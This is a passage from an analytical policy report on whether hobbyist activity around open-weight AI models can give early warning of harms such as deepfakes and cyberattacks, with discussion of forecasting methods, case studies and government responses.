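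There are also very few steps between an image model's output and the harm. A sexual image of a real person can injure her as soon as others see it, whereas a fraudster with a well-written email still has to find someone who believes it. The photographs needed to make such an image are often already on social media.

Demand was also visible beforehand. VICE notes that Reddit forums for pasting celebrities' faces onto pornographic pictures had existed for years before r/deepfakes, and the first deepfakes appeared on one of them. Their members were lead users in von Hippel's sense, because they already wanted the result and were making it by hand. A community that already does something harmful and is limited mainly by the skill required is probably a better warning than enthusiasm for a new model.

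The contrast with DALL-E 2 supports the view that open release mattered. OpenAI filtered requests and banned suspicious users, and Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had got the model to produce particularly offensive images. The Grok scandal limits this argument, because it showed that a closed service with weak safeguards can cause the same harm directly, in which case watching hobbyists gives no warning.

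### Cyber attacks and biological weapons

A simple rule helps to show why these lead times don't carry over to other dangers:

date harm becomes possible = latest of the dates on which someone has the model, the skill, the target and the materials

Harm from sexual deepfakes followed as soon as the model became available, because everything else needed had been available for years. If something besides the model is still missing, harm may come years after a surge of hobbyist activity, or not at all.

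A cyber attacker needs a target with a weakness and has to get past its defenders. Skill is becoming less of an obstacle as open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 improve, so cyber attacks may be getting more like the image case. However, defenders can still use a warning to repair their software, whereas a woman whose photographs are online has no comparable way to prepare.

A biological weapon requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill that a downloaded model can't supply. Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that three leading developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help people make such weapons. They also describe early evidence that removing harmful knowledge from training data works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.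 If that holds, an open-weight model trained on such filtered data could lack the dangerous knowledge, and a hobbyist would not restore it by removing the model's refusals. Counting uncensored uploads would then overstate the biological danger.

Deepfakes spread through thousands of separate acts, so researchers could track their growth and correct early mistakes. A biological attack might be a single event, with no earlier attacks to track.

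### Surges that led to little harm

Image generation is an easy case to choose in hindsight because harm followed. A fair check must also include surges of hobbyist activity that were followed by little harm, and most of what people did with Stable Diffusion belongs in that group. Of the 10,991 variants in the Oxford sample, 810 depicted identifiable people, 411 advertised sexual content and 127 did both. The other 90% did neither, so anyone who treated the total number of variants as a measure of danger would have been counting mostly harmless work.

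Face-swapping also had harmless uses. When Reddit closed r/deepfakes, it left up offshoot forums that banned pornography. MIT Technology Review (2020) listed useful, humorous and mundane examples of synthetic media.

Warnings about political deepfakes were a clearer false alarm, at least in the early years. Politicians made up 12% of the subjects in the YouTube deepfakes that Deeptrace examined, and an expert quoted in its report thought it was only a matter of time before someone tried to manipulate an election with the technique. But at the end of 2020, non-consensual pornography still made up 90 to 95% of known deepfake videos. One of the report's two main political cases, an attempted coup in Gabon in January 2019, involved no proven deepfake. The soldiers pointed to the president's odd appearance in a video, but forensic analysts found no sign that it had been manipulated. This evidence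 doesn't cover later elections, when the tools were much better.

Uncensored text models may be another counterexample. Uploads rose for two years, but there was little sign on crime forums that beginners were succeeding with AI. This counterexample is weaker than the political one, because skilled criminals may work outside those forums and reported losses from AI-enabled fraud are large.

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of hobbyist surges, including harmless ones, so there is no reliable figure for how often harm follows. Casper and colleagues' warning shows that the danger from Stable Diffusion was recognisable before the large counts of harm. *The State of Deepfakes* correctly forecast that deepfake pornography would keep growing, but its expectation about elections had not come true on any scale by the end of 2020. The pornography forecast extended a harm that people were already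 committing in large numbers, while the election forecast relied on what the technology could do and on a motive that its users had not yet shown.

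## Testing whether a signal gives real warning

With hindsight, a monitoring team can find some hobbyist activity that came before almost any event. To test whether a signal gives real warning, the team has to record forecasts made with it and compare their results with what it could have predicted without watching hobbyists. None of the main studies of hobbyist activity set a rule for raising an alarm in advance and scored it on later events. 10a Labs compared uploads with applications after both had happened, and the other censuses and the Oxford study of deepfake add-ons were also descriptive. These studies therefore don't show whether hobbyist activity can forecast anything.

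### Setting up a fair test

Before it sees any results, the team must write down the event, the alarm rule and the period each alarm covers, because someone who can adjust these afterwards can nearly always make a signal look good. For date 2, the event might be that an open-weight model solves half the tasks in a named private test. The alarm might fire when three unconnected groups publish partial reproductions within 30 days, and count as correct if the event follows within 60 days.

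Each forecast in a test on past events may use only the information that was available on its date, because today's data includes knowledge nobody had then. The team needs dated copies of everything because the record changes later. Uploads disappear when accounts are deleted, and index scores such as Epoch AI's change between editions.

Research on software security shows how much such choices matter. In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) tried to predict which of 38,129 publicly known software flaws would get a published exploit, code that attacks through the flaw. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most events and raises few false alarms. They then made the test more realistic step by step.

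| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws | 84% |
| Realistic mix, with 17% exploited | 69% |
| Learning from earlier flaws and predicting later ones | 39% |
| Leaving out flaws that already had an exploit when they became public | 5% |

Over the same steps, accuracy (the share of predictions that were right) rose from 84% to 96%. By the end, so few flaws had exploits that a program could be right nearly every time by always predicting "no". The scarcity of exploits also explains part of the last drop in F1, but F1 was still 17% on a comparison set with equally few exploits. Most of the apparent skill had come from predicting exploits that anyone could have looked up. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to count uploads as early warning of an open-weight release that had already happened.

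A signal also has to beat the simplest alternative forecast, which for date 2 is the date a closed model first shows the capability plus the usual lag. Suppose that first date is 1 January and the usual lag is five and a half months, which gives a forecast of 15 June. A hobbyist alarm fires on 20 May, and an open-weight model matches the closed one on 10 June. The alarm counts as a hit with 21 days of lead time, but it adds very little because the simple forecast, available since January, was off by only five days. Hobbyist signals would be more useful when a match comes much sooner or later than usual, so the team should report those cases separately.

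The basic results are hits, misses, false alarms and lead times. Two ratios summarise the first three:

share of alarms that are right = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

share of events caught = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

The median lead time should count each miss as zero days. Otherwise a rule that catches only a few slow, obvious cases will seem to give ample warning.

If the forecasts are probabilities, the team can use the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. In the earlier example with five gaps, a gap still open after three and a half months had a 60% chance of closing by the end of the sixth month. A rival forecast that is always 60% scores 0.16 when the gap closes in time and 0.36 when it doesn't. If hobbyist activity persuades the team to forecast 80%, the team scores 0.04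 when the gap closes in time and 0.64 when it doesn't. The signal therefore improves the team's score only if it raises the forecast mainly for gaps that close in time.

### Why correlations prove little

A researcher with monthly figures for uploads and applications might look for a lagged correlation by measuring how closely each month's applications follow the uploads of one month earlier, two months earlier, and so on. If the match is best at three months, uploads may lead applications by about that long. However, any two series that keep growing will correlate strongly at almost any delay. Comparing month-to-month changes instead of monthly totals removes much of this problem.

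A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, is stricter because it includes a rival forecast. In its simplest form it compares two equations:

applications this month = a + b × applications last month

applications this month = a + b × applications last month + c × uploads last month

The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. If the second equation predicts better by more than chance would explain, past uploads contain useful information about applications. This doesn't mean that uploads cause applications, because a new base model might increase both, with uploads rising first. In that case, the team could watch for new base models instead.

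Neither method has much chance of detecting a real effect here. The 10a Labs census covers 26 full months, so a Granger test that looks back three months has only 23 months from which to estimate seven parameters. The surge in uploads after one tool's release would also dominate the last few of those months.

For date 2 there may be only a few dozen useful model releases. If hobbyist activity has a true correlation of 0.3 with how soon a match comes, a study of 30 releases would have about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. It would need about 85 releases for an 80% chance. With 30 releases, only a measured correlation above 0.36 counts as significant, so a study that found the effect would exaggerate it. Trying six different delays also makes false positives more likely. If the six tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of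 at least one would be about one in four.

Collecting data daily would add rows without increasing the number of releases. Splitting each release into results on many benchmarks doesn't help much either, because one strong model can close a dozen gaps on the same day. Simple counts are just as uncertain. If an alarm rule catches 8 of 10 matches, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. A team that starts now will probably need years to show that a date 2 signal works, though it could find out much sooner that one is useless.

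### How often an alarm is right

An alarm's reliability depends on how rare true events are, as well as on how many of them it catches. In an illustrative example, hobbyists and small companies make 1,000 claims that an open-weight model has reached the frontier, and 10% of them are true. An alarm fires for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
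| True claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False claims | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The chance that an alarm is right is:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%

The alarm is four times as likely to fire for a true claim as for a false one, but more than two thirds of alarms are still false. If only 1% of claims were true, just 4% of alarms would be right.

Independent re-testing makes the alarm much more reliable. Suppose outside testers re-examine all 260 claims that set off the alarm, using a test that 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass. Then 72 true claims and 9 false ones pass, so 89% of confirmed alarms are correct (72/81). But the two stages together miss 28 of the 100 true claims, and the lead time now starts only when the testers finish.

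The improvement depends on the second test being independent of the first. If both use the same public benchmark, a model that did well only because of contamination may pass twice. If 60% of the false claims that set off the alarm also passed the re-test, 108 false claims would remain alongside the 72 true ones, and only 40% of confirmed alarms would be correct. A private test with different questions is far more useful than a second run of the original one.

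### False claims of parity

In early 2023, Alpaca and similar imitations of OpenAI's models led many people to believe that small open-weight models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The makers of one of them, Vicuna, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models, with up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers compared the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

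On benchmarks, however, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement in factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes made the models worse. The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters without expert knowledge often missed the errors. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same tidy format, but the imitation model's explanation was entirely wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing the human raters with GPT-4 would not have exposed the problem.

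The result reflects the methods of its time. Gudibande and colleagues used small base models and mostly everyday conversations, whereas later distillation from reasoning models raised scores on hard science questions. Even in 2023, training on answers to one narrow kind of factual question considerably improved performance on that kind. For a warning system, the result means that users' votes are a poor basis for declaring date 2.

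Reflection 70B was a different kind of false alarm, because its benchmark scores were wrong. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, announced that he had fine-tuned a Llama model into the world's best open-source model. He also claimed it could compete with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, as The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports. Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and five days later Shumer wrote "I got ahead of myself", according to IBM.

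VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later blamed a bug in the testing code for some of the inflated scores. The model's corrected score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, though two other scores rose slightly. Chaudhary also released the training data and code, and users of r/LocalLLaMA began checking them the same day. One found many instances of the phrase "as an AI language model" in the data, which suggested that much of it came from ChatGPT. Another pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that would support his account.

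Some users suspected that the online version of Reflection 70B was secretly passing their requests to Claude. Chaudhary denied it, and later evidence did not settle the matter. A warning team can avoid the question by testing only weights it has downloaded and run itself.

In the milder 2026 case of Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability, CAISI exposed the discrepancy with an unpublished test that hobbyists didn't have.

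These cases suggest that hobbyist communities are better at checking claims than at predicting releases. Once someone publishes a model, thousands of people can run it, compare its parameters with those of other models and look for mistakes in the data. Predicting a release requires knowledge of a company's plans, which outsiders such as EleutherAI's volunteers rarely have. In the illustrative example, hobbyists would be more useful for the re-test than for the alarm. Their checks are more convincing when they rerun a test or inspect the files than when they report that a model feels as good as ChatGPT.

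### Flu searches and software attacks

Google Flu Trends is the best-known cautionary example for this kind of forecasting. Starting in 2008, it used Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu, a week or two before official figures based on doctor visits were available. Researchers led by the political scientist David Lazer reported in 2014 that it had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks starting in August 2011, at one point by a factor of more than two. It had also missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

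Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms fitted past flu seasons by coincidence. Google also kept changing its search engine, including its search suggestions, which altered what people typed. Even official figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than the system did. Lazer's team got better results by combining the two sources, so the searches contained some useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

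Attempts to predict attacks on software from social media have had more measurable success. For *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015) collected 287,717 Twitter posts about numbered software flaws over a year. They found evidence of real attacks on 77 (1.3%) of the 5,865 flaws that became public in that time. An alarm based on the standard severity score was right less than 9% of the time at best. A program that combined Twitter posts with severity scores and other public data was right 45% of the time, with a median lead of two days over the first detection record from the security company Symantec.

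The first Twitter posts about a flaw typically came ten days before Symantec's record, but most contained too little information to show that an attack was likely. Counting from the first post would therefore have exaggerated the lead time fivefold. In about 20% of cases, the first post came after the record, so Twitter could not have given a warning.

Even the two-day lead may be an overestimate, because it is measured to Symantec's record and the first attack may have happened earlier. Sabottke and colleagues also mostly mixed earlier and later flaws when they trained and tested the program, which is one of the choices that inflated results in the experiments by Bullough and colleagues. The outcome data came largely from one company, and *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020) shows that relying on a single vendor can bias a program towards the flaws that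 vendor tracks.

Researchers also disagree about whether Twitter adds anything. Sabottke and colleagues found that it improved on severity scores and database information. Bullough and colleagues found no improvement over the official written description of each flaw, which is free and immediately available. The two results may be compatible, since Sabottke's team was predicting real attacks and Bullough's was predicting published attack code, but they show that Twitter's apparent value depends heavily on which source it is compared with.

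The best current system is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which many security teams use to decide what to repair first. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) trained its third version on data up to 31 October 2022, made forecasts as of 1 December, and compared them with attacks over the next 30 days. At one setting, attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of the flaws it flagged, and it caught 67.8% of all the flaws they tried to exploit. Flagging the flaws with the highest severity scores gave 6.5% and 32.3%. Flagging only those on a US government list of flaws known to have been attacked was fairly precise, at 53.2%, but caught just 5.9%.

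EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Attackers exploited nearly 8,000 of about 192,000 flaws that month, so giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's error was roughly 60% lower than that, which is still impressive.

This success is only limited evidence about hobbyist signals. Only three of the system's 1,477 inputs count Twitter posts. EPSS also gets credit for predicting further attacks on flaws that attackers already use. Jacobs and colleagues recorded attacks on 12,243 different flaws over 78 months, an average of 157 new ones a month, so most of the nearly 8,000 flaws attacked in December must have been attacked before. Date 2, by contrast, is by definition a first occurrence, the kind of event Bullough and colleagues found hard to predict.

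| Condition | Google Flu Trends | Software attacks | Hobbyist AI communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough events to learn from | Weekly figures, but few flu seasons | Thousands of attacked flaws a month | A few dozen major releases |
| A separate record of what happened | Yes, from doctors | Yes, from networks of sensors, with gaps | Yes for dates 1 to 3 if someone runs the tests; poor for date 4 |
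| Signals that clearly refer to the event | No, many searches only sounded like flu | Yes, through flaw numbers | Yes for a named model, rarely for a capability |
| People with direct knowledge | Only partly, since many searchers were not ill | Often, among researchers and victims | Yes on what runs at home, rarely on coming releases |
| Beats a simple rival | No | Yes for EPSS, disputed for Twitter alone | Untested |

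AI communities meet these conditions best for narrow, frequent events. For example, a team could test whether requests for repackaged copies predict which new models application builders will adopt, because there are many models and most have clear names. The closest precedent may be a study by Horawalavithana and colleagues, described in *STRisk* (2024), a paper on data breach risk. They used discussion of software flaws on Twitter and Reddit to predict activity in GitHub projects, which is much like predicting applications from forum posts. AI communities meet the conditions least well for date 2, where events are rare and the people with direct knowledge work for the companies.

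### Gaming and drift

Once people act on a signal, others have a reason to manipulate it. Sabottke and colleagues found that someone could buy 15,000 fake Twitter accounts for less than $300, and they simulated attacks on their program using such accounts. Even a million random posts did not push the share of alarms that were correct below 50%. Accounts that copied the wording of posts about real attacks cut that share to 30%, and those that also imitated real users' profiles cut it to about 20%.

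Restricting the program to the most informative 20% of users protected it against the cruder attacks without making it less precise. *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media* (2019) similarly describes a way to identify, in hindsight, accounts whose warnings proved reliable. A team using such a list should choose accounts based on one period and score them on the next, since a few will have good records by luck. It should also watch for stolen accounts, because with a short list an attacker needs to take over fewer of them to distort the signal.

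Promotion can distort a signal even when the product is good. On 24 October 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a user on X alleged that the company had paid foreign influencers to promote its products and asked them not to disclose it. Huxiu's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) reported six days later that the company had not responded. Yet *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth overall. On one test of long computer tasks, Artificial Analysis gave it 67%, slightly above Moonshot's own figure of 65.7%. By testing the model itself, a team can avoid both trusting enthusiasm that may have been paid for and dismissing a real advance as advertising.

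Signals also differ in how hard they are to fake. Bots can easily inflate downloads and votes, and EPSS did not try to filter bots out of its Twitter counts. A downloadable model that passes a private test is much harder to fake. Signals that are easy to fake can still help a team decide what to test first, but they shouldn't set off an alarm by themselves.

Even if nobody cheats, a signal can stop working when conditions change. Dumitraș (2015) explains that Sabottke's team could not reproduce the performance of an earlier system for predicting attack code. People had begun publishing such code on blogs and mailing lists instead of in central databases, and attackers were exploiting a smaller share of flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the third version of EPSS became slightly less accurate over two years. Regular maintenance can offset this. According to Empirical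 Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the fifth version scored 0.633 on data from May 2026 and the fourth scored 0.514, while random guessing would score about 0.025. EPSS can be retrained often because it has thousands of new outcomes every month. With a system for date 2, it would take many months to find out that the signal had stopped working.

Platforms can also cut off the data. The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database, which several early studies relied on, stopped offering full copies in 2012 and then blocked automated collection. In 2017, Bullough and colleagues could not exactly repeat one of those studies because the data were no longer public. In 2023, Twitter ended free access for researchers and Reddit began charging heavy users of its data. If a warning depends on one site, a sudden drop in data may mean only that the site has changed its rules. The team should log every interruption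 and collect from at least two sources at once, so that it can estimate what it has lost.

People may behave differently once they know someone is watching. Hobbyists can move to private servers. If a company learns that observers treat its contributions to llama.cpp as a sign of a coming model, it can hold the code back until release day. Bullough and colleagues similarly note that attackers may switch to less defended targets if predictions become widely known. The researchers consider this a partial success for defenders, since the new targets are presumably less attractive.

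A warning that works can look like a false alarm, because defenders who patch their software in time prevent the predicted harm. A team can reduce this problem for date 4 by counting attempted attacks as well as damage. EPSS, for example, records every attempt its sensors detect, whether or not it succeeds.

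## Deciding what to do when a signal appears

A warning helps only if someone has already decided how to respond. Governments took more than a year to respond to deepfake forums and to Stable Diffusion, but open-weight models now match closed ones in cyber skills within about four to seven months. A government that starts planning its response when the warning arrives will usually finish too late.

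### NTIA's scheme

The most complete official plan for deciding when to act dates from 2024, when NTIA advised the US government on open-weight models. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting these models, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and consider acting if the risks of open weights substantially outweighed the benefits.

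For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep at least one leading indicator, a threshold for it and a set of possible responses. NTIA's first leading indicator is what closed models can already do, because open-weight models tend to follow. Another is how fast closed and open-weight models are each improving, which helps show when an open-weight model is about to catch up. Indicators can also be social, such as how widely people have adopted a system. Counts of repackaged copies and catalogue entries would be social indicators too, although NTIA's examples don't include them.

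NTIA wants officials to track the policymaking runway because restrictions on weights work best before any open-weight model has the capability. Afterwards, it may be impossible to remove the capability completely. The time officials have for making a decision is shorter than the runway itself:

time to decide = runway − time to confirm the capability − time to carry out the response

Suppose the runway is six months, testers need one month to confirm what the closed model can do, and the response takes three months. Officials then have two months to decide. A law that takes 15 months to pass would arrive ten months after the open-weight model, even if officials decided at once. The prepared responses are therefore probably the most valuable part of the scheme.

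NTIA's *Appendix* works through one example, the risk that AI models enable more people inside the country to build a weapon. Its grid plots the skill a person still needs when using the model against how hard the materials are to get. In the appendix, "hobbyist" means a home scientist, not someone who runs AI models for fun.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
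|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
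| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with lightly regulated materials, officials would consider restricting which materials people can buy, or restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain classes. If a better model lowered the required skill to a hobbyist's, officials could also consider security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, say, biological data.

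The same drop in required skill, from postgraduate to hobbyist, matters most in the bottom row, where it changes the suggested response from doing nothing to restricting models. A further drop, from hobbyist to average adult, doesn't change the suggested response anywhere in the grid. A monitoring team using the grid should therefore put most of its effort into finding out when hobbyists can do what used to take a postgraduate degree.

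NTIA presents the grid as an illustration and leaves the real values to specialists. The grid's main weakness is that it doesn't account for when a restriction is imposed. NTIA suggests restricting models in the same cells whether or not their weights are already public, though by its own reasoning a restriction would achieve far less after release.

### What became of the recommendation

CAISI says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It must also assess what American and rival systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and what security weaknesses those might bring. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan also calls for CAISI to evaluate national security risks with frontier developers. This work covers NTIA's first step and part of the second, but none of the tasks CAISI lists involves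 setting a threshold or preparing a response.

The plan also strongly favours open models, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains. NTIA designed the monitoring for these models, but R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* notes that the plan gives the agency the job of speeding up their adoption by small and medium-sized businesses.

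US policy on testing open models shifted back and forth in 2026. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported that a voluntary federal review of advanced models would exclude open ones. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported preparations to include powerful open-weight models. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

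CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Independence matters because a warning threshold is of little use if the testers can't announce an unwelcome result.

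### Testing and trimming before release

Officials have the most influence while a developer still offers a model only through its own service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, four days before that date. K3 was well behind the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the agencies could run, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark. The assessment does not mention any request to Moonshot to change or delay anything. TechInformed reports that the company then released the weights.

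The windows between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights are short but easy to spot. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October with the weights promised by 4 November. Willison noted the K3.1 Pro gap at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Z.ai took two weeks to release the weights for GLM-5.3. In each case, the developer's own announcement opened the window, so officials did not need hobbyists to find it. Support code in a public project such as llama.cpp could at best give officials a few extra days to prepare their tests.

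A developer can use the time before release to reduce a dangerous skill. Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

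Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The comparison version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%. K3 had succeeded on 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain over K3 (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

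Outside tests also show how much skill the trimmed model kept. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The trimmed model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, a level no open-weight model had reached before. AISI could not test the untrimmed version, so its results don't show how much the trimming helped.

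Moonshot stopped there because of how its model compared with rivals' models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The rule is clear and other developers could copy it, but the level of skill it permits rises whenever closed models improve. It gives defenders a head start of roughly three months, whether or not they have finished preparing by then.

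Closed developers have used rivals' releases similarly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Under such a clause, a false report that an open-weight model has caught up could lead a developer to weaken the safeguards on a closed one, so claims like the one about Reflection 70B need checking before anyone relies on them.

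Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The panel has to give facts and reasons, some of which could come from well-documented community tests. An alert would be most useful before the weights are released, since a recall doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

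### Watching forums during the GPT-2 release

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented case of a developer using online communities to decide whether to publish weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company monitored public forums during the release, including anonymous ones with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. OpenAI treated public discussion as an early indicator of private development.

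Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into three groups by skill. On public forums, they expected to see people with few skills and moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool. They did not expect to see state-backed and similarly well-resourced groups there, and left those mostly to specialists.

The monitoring found discussion of misuse but no actual cases. That discussion had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier interest to press coverage of the launch. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and none had visibly begun writing code for spam or phishing. Others had built harmless tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord. These tools could have been misused, but the researchers saw little immediate risk from them.

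OpenAI counted this minimal evidence of misuse among its reasons for releasing the two largest models. The team sensibly looked for code and plans in the forums and did not just count mentions. However, Solaiman and colleagues don't give a threshold that would have stopped the release, and a quiet forum was weak evidence about the groups they considered most able to misuse the model. The team also expected that an easy-to-use interface could one day enable unskilled people to cause harm, but admitted that it would be hard to predict when. The later history of uncensored models and Ollama's catalogue supports this concern.

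### How defenders used a head start

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a much larger attempt to use the time before a capability spreads. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to selected technology and security firms but withheld it from the public, because it feared the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified because the software industry needed time to prepare.

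The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. The aim was for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Finding the flaws proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers, most of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

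In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that defenders had fixed so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had already answered such doubts in its progress report, saying that it was still early in the 90 days the industry normally allows for repairs and that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

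The situation had not improved much after nearly five months. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, though Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Maintainers rated 51% of the flaws as serious, while Claude rated 92% as serious.

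Many of the 26,153 findings are minor or unconfirmed, and the ledger leaves out much of what partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The delay is still serious for open-source software. At the rate implied by either total, maintainers would need between about two and four years to fix the roughly 2,100 flaws that had been reported to them but not yet fixed. By comparison, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

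At those rates, a hobbyist signal that gave defenders three extra weeks would have allowed only a few dozen more repairs, too few to solve the problem, whereas funding maintainers could have sped up repairs throughout. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders and points them to the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. Both measures help against undiscovered flaws, and organisations can start on them without waiting for a signal.

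### Responses for each date

Defenders have to fit the response to what has already happened as well as to the danger.

| Latest date reached | What people can still do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a closed model has the capability | Test it, give defenders early access, ask open-weight developers to trim or delay | Foreign developers may refuse |
| 2: an open-weight model has it | Patch software, screen purchases of dangerous materials, supervise hosted access | Nobody can recall the weights |
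| 3: it runs on ordinary hardware | Set platform rules, remove ready-made tools, protect likely victims | Private use leaves few traces |
| 4: many people use it, some for harm | Respond to attacks, support victims, prosecute | Some of the harm has already happened |

Preparing for biological weapons mainly means controlling what a person needs besides a model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and customers, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and try to detect outbreaks earlier. These measures also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if the warning proves false. For sexual deepfakes, useful responses include quick removal from social media and help for the people depicted. NTIA says more generally that the most effective measures will often concern something other than the model.

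### Whether takedowns work

Removing a dangerous model from a hosting site is an obvious response, but a few surviving copies are enough to keep the capability available. If a removal effort catches each copy with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

chance that no copy survives = (share of copies removed)^(number of copies)

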